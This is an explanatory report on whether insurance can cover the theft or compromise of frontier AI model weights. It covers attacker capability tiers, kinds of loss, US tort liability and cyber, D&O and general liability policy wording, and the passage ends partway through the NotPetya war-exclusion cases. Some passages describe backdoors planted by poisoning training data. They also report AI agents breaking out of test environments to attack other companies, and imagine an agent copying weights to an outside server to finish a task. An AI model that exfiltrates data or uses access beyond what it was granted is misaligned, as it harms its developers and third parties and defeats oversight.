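# Can Insurance Cover the Theft or Compromise of Frontier AI Models?

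## What would the theft or compromise of a frontier model cost, and who would pay?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company that keeps its model private stores it on servers that criminals, rivals and foreign governments have reason to attack. Businesses usually buy insurance against such break-ins, and AI developers do too. Whether insurance can cover the theft or compromise of a frontier model depends on how large the losses would be, who would suffer them, and how much of them the developer would be legally liable for.

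### Weights, theft and compromise

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. One set of files holds them, and with them the whole result of training. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a frontier model's files run to terabytes. To run the model, someone with a copy needs only computers and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent for about 750 words, at 2024 prices, and thought that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The files are also easy to move. OpenAI's staff took one model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to a news report that the legal scholar Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial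 Intelligence* (2026).

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weight files. The developer still has the original and can go on selling access to it, but permanently loses exclusive control. A court might order a known thief to delete a copy, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can monitor how customers use it, suspend accounts and correct faults. It can do none of this to a stolen copy, and whoever holds that copy can train away the model's safeguards. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

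Model compromise is the unauthorised alteration or control of a model, or of the systems that train and run it. An attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) describes attackers who poison training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when triggered. An attacker might also sabotage a model so that it performs badly, or hijack access to it and run it on the developer's own computers without copying the weights. A developer can often repair such damage by restoring a clean copy and shutting the intruder out, if it notices the intrusion and knows when the tampering began. Until the developer repairs the model, customers keep using the altered version. RAND's 2024 study covered theft but not attacks on a model's integrity, so the evidence on attackers applies better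 to theft than to compromise.

### Who could steal the weights

RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to the techniques behind the models without changing any of the five definitions.

| Category | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
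|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state resources | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

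Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker, and so on up the scale, although RAND is more tentative about the top level, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Laboratories do not publish their levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some SL4 work. If that guess is roughly right, most laboratories can stop a lone professional, may stop a criminal gang, and cannot count on stopping a state.

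States are therefore the most capable of the likely thieves, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed that insiders are a serious danger, so a theft need not begin with a foreign government. The thief's identity also matters to an insurer because policies commonly exclude acts of war and some exclude state-backed attacks. The OC categories measure only an attacker's ability, not how likely anyone is to attempt a theft or what they would do with a stolen model. An intelligence service might use a copy quietly for years, while a criminal might sell it to anyone.

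### Four kinds of loss

The developer's first expense is incident response. It has to pay investigators and lawyers, find out how the thief got in, and rebuild the systems the thief reached, and it may have to take services offline in the meantime. This is a first-party loss, meaning that the insured company suffers it directly. The running example below uses a figure of $50 million, which is not based on an actual weight theft. Some of the spending would be hard to classify. After a theft, a laboratory might decide to raise its security to SL4 or SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that equivalent protection for a laboratory's techniques would involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. An insurer could reasonably treat much of that spending as overdue investment rather than a cost of the theft.

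Lost income and lost advantage make up a larger first-party loss, and one that is harder to measure. Training cost is a poor guide to it, because the developer keeps the model it paid for. It measures what the thief saved. RAND cited $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both figures are now old, and Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that put large American technology companies' AI spending for the year above $700 billion. The developer loses money only if the thief, or someone the thief supplies, takes customers from it or catches up with its research. Weights can help with the research too, because they reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

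The advantage also fades over time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole nothing could match the stolen model two years later with one eighth of the computing power. Most of the loss therefore falls in the first months, and its size depends on how far ahead the developer was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write of advantages that took "years and billions of dollars to establish", which supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

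Another cost is third-party liability, which is what the developer owes to other people it has harmed. In *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover against those liabilities. Their estimate also includes chatbot injuries, copyright claims and any other legal claim against an AI company, with no separate figure for theft.

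The last loss is uncompensated harm to outsiders. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the governance of frontier AI, describes the case that worries specialists most, in which someone steals an advanced system and uses it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper calls the possible damage catastrophic but gives no monetary estimate there. The $100 billion in the running example illustrates the scale of such an event and is not a forecast. It would equal $10 million for each of 10,000 deaths.

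Victims would go uncompensated for several reasons. Some would never learn that a stolen model was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to obtain someone's bank password, where the victim may have no idea that AI played any part. Other harms, such as election interference, are not the kinds of injury or property damage for which courts award money. Judges sometimes refuse to impose liability that they consider enormous or indeterminate. And a company may be what economists call judgment-proof, meaning that it owes more in damages than it can pay.

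Harm to third parties consists of the part the developer is liable for and the part that goes uncompensated. When a court orders the developer to pay, the loss moves from the victims to the developer, and the total rises only by the legal costs. Adding the developer's liability to the full harm would therefore count the same damage twice.

### When a developer is liable for what a thief does

In the United States, the division between those shares depends on tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. Judges made most of this law, and it varies by state. The general rule is negligence, which requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND primer (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), explains that AI developers already have this duty without any new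 statute. The duty covers how they store a model as well as how they release it.

Products liability, the partly stricter set of rules for defective goods, does not apply to the theft of a model. It applies to those who sell or distribute a product, and a developer whose employee steals the weights has not sold or distributed them. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan considers an insider who steals a poorly guarded model and uses one of its dangerous capabilities to kill many people. He concludes that the developer's liability would fall under negligence rather than products liability. The result could differ if an intruder tampers with a model that customers are already paying to use, because the developer has distributed that model. A court that regards AI systems as products, as a federal trial court in Florida did in a 2025 ruling on a chatbot, might then hear both negligence and products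 liability claims.

A victim who sues in negligence must first show that the developer's security fell short of reasonable care. The RAND primer lists strong security for model weights among the precautions developers may wish to take. Courts also give great weight to what the rest of an industry does, so a laboratory still at SL2 when its competitors had reached SL3 would have a weak defence. A laboratory that matched its competitors would have a better one, even if none of them could have kept a state out.

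The victim must also show that the misuse was foreseeable. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable, but judges apply this test very differently, according to the primer. Public debate about the misuse of AI, and the precautions that developers themselves take against it, make it hard for a developer to claim that it could not have foreseen misuse, though the novelty of the harm helps its case. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier study of a similar problem, treats whether a vulnerability was already known to have been exploited as an issue in deciding who is liable for a hacker's crime. It expects existing law to cope with small and medium-sized attacks, but a stolen frontier model might cause a far larger one.

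Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical stolen model to argue, by analogy from older cases, that a developer could be liable even though the thief did the harm. He cites a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, that a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. He also relies on *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and use as a murder weapon. The comparison is close for a model that could help make a pathogen, but looser for one whose worst likely use is fraud. Courts have also shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to divide over AI as they have over guns.

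Causation may be the hardest element to prove against a developer whose model a state has stolen. The victim has to show that the developer's carelessness led to the harm. If the developer neglected an ordinary precaution, but a foreign intelligence service took the weights by a method the precaution would not have stopped, then the carelessness did not cause the theft. The victim must also trace the harm to the stolen model, and the developer has no record of how a copy on the thief's machines is used. Courts sometimes relax these demands. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation where carelessness had raised the chance of the kind of accident that followed.

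In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers liable for the damage their models cause, however careful they were. He compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law already imposes this strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not collect all the benefits their models bring to society, so making them pay all the costs would discourage useful work. That objection seems strong against liability for releasing a model but weaker against liability for failing to guard one, since the public gains little from poor security. In any case, van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

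*Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that developers' own AI agents recently broke into other companies' systems, and that a California statute, Assembly Bill 316, limits the defences available in AI cases. Those incidents involved no thief, so they are little guide to how an intervening crime affects liability. A developer may end up paying even if no court decides that question. The RAND primer says litigation across many states is so expensive that a developer or its insurer will often prefer to settle before a verdict.

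### How insurance works

Under an insurance policy, a company pays a set sum, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay certain losses if they occur. The company usually pays the first part of any covered loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. An exclusion removes a cause or kind of loss from coverage.

The premium has to cover the insurer's expected payout, its expenses, and a margin for profit and error. If a theft has a 2% chance in a given year and would cost the insurer $300 million, the expected payout is $6 million a year, so the premium must be higher than that.

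Few insurers want to risk $300 million on one customer, so a large company's broker combines several policies into a coverage tower. A $300 million tower might consist of six policies with limits of $50 million each. The insurer at the bottom pays the first $50 million of a loss, the next pays the second $50 million, and the one at the top pays only when the loss exceeds $250 million. Each insurer may buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to pass on part of its risk. An insurer that cannot find reinsurance for a risk will usually sell less coverage for it.

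Insurance can also weaken buyers' incentive to take care, because someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this problem, called moral hazard, grows with the policy limit. He lists the tools insurers use against it: deductibles, prices that reflect each customer's risk, monitoring, safety conditions, and refusal to insure or to pay. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that these tools can sometimes make an insured company safer than an uninsured one.

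Adverse selection arises when an insurer cannot tell safe customers from risky ones. Suppose two laboratories each want $300 million of cover, and one has a 1% yearly chance of theft while the other has a 3% chance. Before expenses, a fair yearly price would be $3 million for the safer laboratory and $9 million for the other. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both $6 million. The safer laboratory finds this poor value and drops out, leaving the insurer with only the customer it undercharged.

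### The running example

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical laboratory, and all its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The laboratory faces a 2% chance each year that someone steals its weights. A theft would cost it $50 million in response expenses and $5 billion in lost income and competitive advantage. If a theft occurs, there is a 5% chance that the thief or a later holder causes $100 billion of harm to others. The laboratory has a coverage tower of $300 million.

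| Loss (all figures assumed) | Size if it happens | Chance in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | $50 million | 2% | $1 million |
| Lost income and advantage | $5 billion | 2% | $100 million |
| External harm | $100 billion | 2% × 5% = 0.1% | $100 million |
| Total | | | $201 million |

The table has no separate row for liability because liability is whatever part of the $100 billion the courts make the laboratory pay. It also has no row for compromise because the example covers only theft.

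On these assumptions, half of the expected loss comes from external harm after a theft, which would happen once in a thousand years. This is also the least certain part of the estimate. If the chance of external harm after a theft were 10% instead of 5%, the total expected loss would rise to $301 million a year, and an insurer could not judge from any record of past thefts which percentage is more accurate.

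In a year with a theft, if the policies cover it at all, the insurance tower would pay for the response and a small part of the laboratory's own loss. The laboratory's owners would bear the rest of the $5 billion. If the external harm followed, its victims would bear the $100 billion, minus any damages they could prove in court and the laboratory could afford to pay.

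## Which of these losses do existing insurance policies cover?

Cyber insurance pays some of a company's own costs after a break-in and some of the claims that others bring against it. AI companies hold it alongside other common corporate policies, such as general liability, according to brokers quoted by Hindustan Times. Whether these policies pay after the theft of model weights depends on their exact wording. A large laboratory's broker would negotiate changes to any standard form, but the forms that insurers publish are the starting point for that negotiation.

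The main example here is a specimen cyber policy from Chubb (2019), a large international insurer. For comparison, Beazley, a British insurer, sets out its cyber clauses in *Policy wording and guidance* and explains how it applies them.

### Does copying the weights count as a covered event?

An insurer pays only after an event that meets the policy's definition of a covered event, called the trigger. Chubb pays response costs after a "Cyber Incident", which includes any actual or reasonably suspected "Network Security Failure". That term includes failing to prevent a "Malicious Computer Act", such as malicious "misappropriation, theft, deletion, or destruction of Digital Data". Digital data means software or other electronic information stored on the insured company's systems. Model weights fit that definition, so copying them meets the trigger even if the originals remain in place. Coverage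 for reasonably suspected failures also helps a laboratory that finds signs of an intruder but can't prove that the files were copied.

Beazley's policy produces the same result through different definitions. It defines "security breach" to include a failure of computer security to prevent unauthorized access or use. Its separate term "data breach" would not cover the laboratory's own weights, because it is limited to personal information and information belonging to third parties. Beazley pays for investigators after either kind of breach, and so does a 2026 cyber endorsement published by OSB PLF, a liability fund for Oregon lawyers.

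Theft by an employee should also qualify. Chubb lists data theft separately from unauthorized access, and Beazley includes the use of systems "in an unauthorized manner", so an engineer with a valid password can still trigger either policy. Chubb excludes criminal acts by an insured person, but it attributes to the company only the conduct of senior officers, such as the chief executive or general counsel, acting in their official role.

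Timing could also be a problem if the theft stays hidden for years. Chubb assigns response costs to the policy year in which a senior officer first discovers the incident, so a late discovery need not defeat the claim. For liability, the injured party must make a claim against the laboratory during the policy period, and the theft must fall between a date fixed in the policy and the end of that period. Chubb also excludes incidents that senior officers knew about before its cover began. If a laboratory discovers a theft, changes insurer, and is sued three years later, the new policy may not cover the lawsuit. Even when these conditions are met, a war exclusion could well apply if the thief was a state.

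### Response costs

Once the trigger is met, Chubb pays for outside lawyers, forensic investigators to determine how the thief got in, and a public relations firm. It also pays informants whose evidence leads to an arrest and conviction. A newer British policy form, Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2022), covers response expenses after either a "Cyber Incident" or a "Business Interruption Incident", so a laboratory whose systems never stopped could still claim these expenses.

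Chubb does not cover two of a laboratory's likely costs. The first is the wages of the laboratory's own staff, who would probably do much of the rebuilding. The second is raising security "to a level beyond that which existed prior to the applicable Cyber Incident", so a laboratory that responded to the theft by moving from SL3 to SL4 would have to pay for the improvement itself.

An intellectual property exclusion might remove cover for the remaining costs. Chubb excludes losses arising from the misappropriation of a trade secret "by or on behalf of any Insured", which most naturally means that it will not defend a company that steals someone else's secrets. However, the clause then restores most first-party cover after the theft of "a third party's Trade Secret" without doing the same for the insured's own, so an insurer could argue that theft of the laboratory's own secrets stays excluded.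 The laboratory would answer that a thief does not act on its behalf, and American courts usually read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. The laboratory has the better argument, but it would be safer having the clause rewritten before it needs to make a claim.

### Lost secrets and lost income

Chubb's data recovery cover would not pay for the exclusivity a laboratory loses when its weights are stolen. It pays to replace or restore digital data after "corruption, theft, or destruction", but a laboratory that still has its own copy of the weights has nothing to restore. Recovery costs also exclude the cost of researching and developing data, and "the economic or market value of Digital Data, including Trade Secrets". That exclusion applies to the value of all digital data, so the laboratory would gain nothing by arguing that its weights are not trade secrets. Beazley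 likewise excludes profits, royalties and "lost market share related to data", and it names trade secrets as an example.

Business interruption cover replaces income that a company loses while its systems are down. Chubb requires "an actual Interruption in Service", meaning a detectable interruption or degradation of a computer system's service caused by a malicious act. A thief who copies the weights and leaves everything running causes neither. Beazley requires an actual interruption of the company's business operations, and according to its guidance, a company that still earns all its usual revenue has no income loss under the policy.

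A laboratory might shut down its own service while it searches for the intruder. Beazley's period of loss starts with an "actual and necessary interruption", which could include a shutdown that the investigation required. Chubb's wording is more open to dispute, because the insurer could argue that the laboratory, not the intruder, stopped the service. Even if the policy covered the shutdown, the laboratory would recover little, because Chubb limits the period of loss to 60 days and Beazley to 180, and each insurer pays only after a waiting period.

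The larger obstacle is that Chubb compares the profit the company earned with the profit it would have earned without the interruption, not without the theft. Suppose the laboratory closes its service for three days, and a rival running the stolen weights then takes a tenth of its customers over the next two years. The claim would cover only the three days, less the waiting period. Beazley explicitly excludes "loss of market or any other consequential loss". Either policy would leave out almost all of the $5 billion that the hypothetical laboratory would lose in income and competitive advantage.

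These clauses are more useful when a model is compromised than when it is stolen. If an intruder plants a backdoor and the laboratory has kept a clean copy, Chubb would pay to restore the model from that copy. Without a clean copy, the laboratory would have to train the model again, and the insurer could refuse to pay for that as a research and development cost. Sabotage that slows the service would count as degradation. If the model runs at full speed but gives bad answers, an insurer might contest the claim because the computer system still works.

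### Extortion and liability

A criminal who steals weights may offer to delete them for a price. Chubb expressly covers this threat, since its definition of extortion includes a threat to release or use the "confidential corporate information of an Insured" after a break-in. It reimburses the ransom, even if paid in cryptocurrency, and reasonable related expenses. Beazley covers similar threats but requires its written consent before any payment. Extortion coverage is the only part of a cyber policy in which the value of the weights can affect what the insurer pays, since a thief will demand more for a more valuable secret. However, paying a ransom cannot prove that the thief deleted the weights, and an intelligence service that wants the model for its own use would make no demand.

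The liability section covers claims from outsiders. Chubb pays damages and legal expenses when someone brings a claim over an error, neglect or breach of duty that caused a cyber incident. A negligence suit alleging that the laboratory guarded its weights poorly would qualify. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026) similarly promises to pay damages that the insured is "legally obligated to pay". Both clauses protect the laboratory, not its victims, so a victim who cannot prove that the laboratory is liable gets nothing from the insurer.

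Chubb's policy excludes the harms that would make a stolen frontier model most dangerous. It does not cover bodily injury, including disease and death, except for mental distress caused by an incident. It also excludes physical damage to tangible property, the release of pollutants (including chemicals), and radioactive contamination. If a thief used the model to help make a chemical or biological weapon, the policy would not pay for the resulting deaths, even if a court held the laboratory liable for them. It would be more likely to pay if thieves used the model to defraud bank customers or break into other companies, because those victims mostly suffer financial loss. The property exclusion would not apply to wiped files, since Chubb does not treat digital data as tangible property.

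### Other policies the laboratory might hold

Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers a technology company whose product or service fails its customers through negligence. Insurers often sell it together with cyber cover, as Chubb does in its DigiTech policy (*Cyber insurance coverage & products*). Tech E&O suits a compromise better than a theft. A customer that lost money because its supplier's model contained a backdoor could claim for a faulty service, as with any other fault. If someone only copies the weights, customers still receive the service they paid for and have little to claim. Even for faulty services, cover is becoming less dependable. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a market review by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some insurers now refuse to cover liability for AI outputs or exclude AI errors.

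General liability insurance covers much of the physical harm that cyber policies leave out. It pays claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The families of people killed with the help of a stolen model would therefore seek payment under this policy. Until recently, such a policy probably neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, which insurance specialists call silent cover. Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is silent. Silent cover can help policyholders. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, argues that many traditional policies should cover AI losses, and gives accidents involving autonomous vehicles as an example that fits general liability.

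Insurers have begun to close that opening. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of injury when they arise from generative AI, while CG 35 08 deals with liability for products and completed work, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. A third form, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury and leaves cover for physical harm in place, according to aicentral's newsletter article *The coverage gap*. A laboratory with CG 40 48 on its policy could therefore still claim for deaths, while one with CG 40 47 probably could not.

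Even under CG 40 47, the laboratory could argue that the deaths arose from a burglary, as they might have if someone had stolen a dangerous chemical. The insurer would say that they arose from information the thief got from the model. The lawyers at Fenwick expect the outcome of such disputes to depend heavily on how the claimant describes the wrong, because courts generally look at the nature of the claim more than at the technology involved. The laboratory would thus have a better chance of coverage if it were sued over careless security than over a dangerous model, even if both suits arose from the same theft.

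Insurers do not necessarily use every exclusion available to them. AIG told the Illinois insurance regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions immediately, aicentral reports, and a spokesman later told Hindustan Times that the company adopts ISO's forms automatically. Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By November 2026, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most of their clients had not checked for them.

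Directors' and officers' insurance, or D&O, covers executives whom shareholders or regulators hold personally responsible for a company's failings. After a theft, shareholders might sue, alleging that executives had overstated the laboratory's security. The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI make such a suit more likely. Chubb's cyber policy excludes securities claims, so the suit would normally fall under D&O, which pays to defend and settle the claim but does not cover the lost value of the stolen model.

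Insurers have also written their broadest AI exclusions into this type of policy. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral. Fenwick describes similar "absolute" exclusions that apply to any use, development or deployment of AI. A retailer with such an exclusion would lose cover for a few of its activities, but an AI developer would lose it for almost everything it does and would have little reason to buy the policy.

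The voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 poses a narrower threat to D&O cover. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, an investor on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that if staff report a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny D&O cover. He meant this as a way to give the agreement force, but it could also discourage executives from asking for written reports about weak security.

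The most common kind of intellectual property insurance pays to defend a company accused of infringing a patent or copyright, not for the laboratory's own loss when its secrets are stolen. To cover that loss, an insurer would have to pay for the value of the stolen secret. The insurer and the laboratory would need to agree on that value in advance or argue over it after a theft, when the laboratory has an incentive to claim a high figure. They would also have to decide how much the laboratory had lost if a rival reached the same performance through its own research a few months later.

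### What insurers claim to cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of the market. It compares 55 threats involving AI, such as data poisoning and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 are products or endorsements designed for AI, six are traditional types of policy, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion. AI models helped find and check sources.

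| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public materials name the threat or clearly include it | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent | The policy neither names nor excludes the threat | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | The insurer expressly removes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position | The product is irrelevant, or public evidence is lacking | 969 | 67.8% |

Leung and colleagues coded just over half of insurers' visible positions as affirmative. That figure overstates the cover available because they worked mainly from product pages, press releases, regulatory filings and trade reporting, and did not analyze signed contracts. If an insurer's website named a threat, they coded it as affirmative even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat a claim. They call their count an upper bound and expect a study of contract wording to find substantially less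 affirmative cover.

Leung and colleagues' 55 threats do not include weight theft. The nearest is "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model by sending it many queries, without breaking into the computers that hold it. They coded this threat as affirmatively covered by six products, including standard cyber insurance and tech E&O, and as excluded by Berkley's D&O and E&O endorsement and by exclusions for design professionals. They also list a "compromised foundation model", but as a supply-chain problem for companies that use someone else's model.

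Chubb's specimen policy shows that an affirmative code may be of little use to a laboratory. The survey codes threats, but a laboratory needs to know which losses from each threat the insurer will pay. An insurer can truthfully advertise cover for the theft of a model, pay the investigators, and refuse to pay for the model's lost value. Most of the specialist products address harm done by a working AI system. Munich Re's aiSure backs a supplier's promise about how well its model will perform, and Armilla, a company that arranges AI insurance, covers liability for model errors and failures by agents. These policies mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI, and their limits are small by a frontier laboratory's standards.

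The attention insurers give a threat also reveals little about how often it occurs. In companion research, Leung and three colleagues linked the same catalogue to 3,054 publicly documented incidents. They found that seven products affirmatively covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

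### Cyber insurers move the other way

Cyber insurers have mostly named AI risks in their policies rather than excluded them. The Australian insurer QBE told Reuters that it treats AI as a "risk amplifier" and still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident (*As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*). In its review, Fenwick also calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. The laboratory's claim for response costs depends on a break-in and the copying of data, so it should remain covered even as AI exclusions spread in other types of insurance.

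Naming a risk in a policy can also limit the cover for it. QBE and Beazley have introduced sublimits, which are lower caps within a policy, for "LLMjacking", the unauthorized use of a company's AI systems and one form of model compromise. The Financial Times reported the caps as a possible narrowing of cover. The broker Assured replied in *FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* (2026) that most policies had never mentioned LLMjacking, so explicit cover with a cap is better than uncertain cover. Assured also knows of no cyber claim that an insurer has denied because AI was involved. Explicit but capped cover may well be better for a small business. But a frontier laboratory has far more computing power to steal, so a low cap might leave it worse off than a policy that doesn't mention LLMjacking, under which it could have claimed up to the full limit.

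Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has campaigned against AI exclusions. In an October 2026 letter to leading insurers, Nick Studer, who heads its brokerage arm, called them a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. He added that Marsh would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them, according to Hindustan Times. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping it available. Its objection is still sound for ordinary businesses, which can hardly separate AI from the rest of their work. It is weaker for frontier laboratories, since Studer also accepts in the letter that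 AI agents create "genuinely novel exposures" that insurers, brokers and clients will have to manage together.

### When there is no outside attacker

Cyber policies generally assume that someone commits an identifiable security violation. The incidents in which developers' own agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies have exposed a weakness in that trigger for coverage. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker" and may involve no unauthorized use of credentials. An agent may do damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it.

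The same problem could arise with weights. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent work on its training systems, and the agent copies the weights to an outside server because that helps it finish a task. Chubb's list of triggering acts covers only "malicious or fraudulent" ones. An insurer could argue that software pursuing an assigned goal has no malice, and that no human intended any harm. The laboratory could reply that a network security failure only "includes" failing to stop malicious acts, so other failures may also qualify. That argument might get its response costs covered, but it would not help with business interruption losses, because Chubb's definition of an interruption requires a malicious act.

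Beazley's wording is more favorable to the laboratory. It covers access by an "unauthorized person", which an agent probably is not, but it also covers the use of systems "in an unauthorized manner", which requires neither a person nor malice. The claim would look strong if the laboratory had forbidden the agent to send files outside. If it had instead given the agent broad permissions and vague instructions, the insurer could argue that the agent did what its owner allowed. Reuters reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not classify it as a cyber event.

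An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, makes the same point about the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, saying that the agent had found an efficient route to its objective rather than malfunctioned. The article compares the uncertainty with a dispute over the UK Biobank data breach, in which the parties argued more about the trigger for cover than about the breach. It says insurers are starting to treat closely supervised systems differently from autonomous ones, and suggests that they ask whether a named person is accountable for each system's instructions. A laboratory could reduce the uncertainty by asking its insurer to state explicitly that an agent's unauthorized acts count as a security failure.

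### What the hypothetical laboratory could recover

The hypothetical laboratory has $300 million of cover. Suppose its insurers accept the theft as a covered event and pay the whole $50 million response bill, with no deductible. They pay nothing for the $5 billion of lost income and advantage. If someone then uses the model to cause the $100 billion of external harm, the insurers pay the remaining $250 million, provided a court holds the laboratory liable and no exclusion applies to that kind of harm.

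| Loss | Size if it happens | Insurers pay | Chance in a year | Expected yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | $50 million | $50 million | 2% | $1 million |
| Lost income and advantage | $5 billion | Nothing | 2% | Nothing |
| External harm | $100 billion | $250 million | 0.1% | $250,000 |
| Total | | | | $1.25 million |

The expected payment is 2% × ($50 million + 5% × $250 million), or $1.25 million a year, about 0.6% of the laboratory's $201 million expected loss. If the external harm consisted of deaths and the policies excluded bodily injury, the expected payment would fall to $1 million.

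The size of the coverage tower only partly explains this low figure. If the policies covered the value of the stolen model, any theft would use up the whole $300 million, and the expected payment would be $6 million a year. Under Chubb and Beazley's published wording, 19 out of 20 thefts would use only the first $50 million. Higher limits would not help in those cases, because the policies do not cover the rest of the laboratory's loss.

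## Would a war or state-actor exclusion defeat the claim?

The expected payment of $1.25 million a year assumes that the laboratory's insurers would pay whoever the thief was. But foreign states are the attackers a laboratory is least able to stop, and insurers have refused to pay for war since the eighteenth century. The clause in the policy determines whether that refusal extends to an intelligence service that copies a file. Insurers rewrote those clauses between 2021 and 2023, while American courts were deciding who should pay for the damage done by the NotPetya malware.

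### What the NotPetya cases decided

In 2017, intruders broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses use to send tax and invoice data to Ukraine's government. They hid a backdoor in the program's updates. On 27 June, the NotPetya malware spread through those updates, encrypting files and leaving computers unusable in at least 64 countries, including Russia. It reached the American drug maker Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. It infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). The trade publication Carrier Management (2023) reported that Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion.

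Merck claimed under its property insurance, which expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage. It had 26 policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Many insurers later settled, but eight were still disputing $699 million when the appeal was heard.

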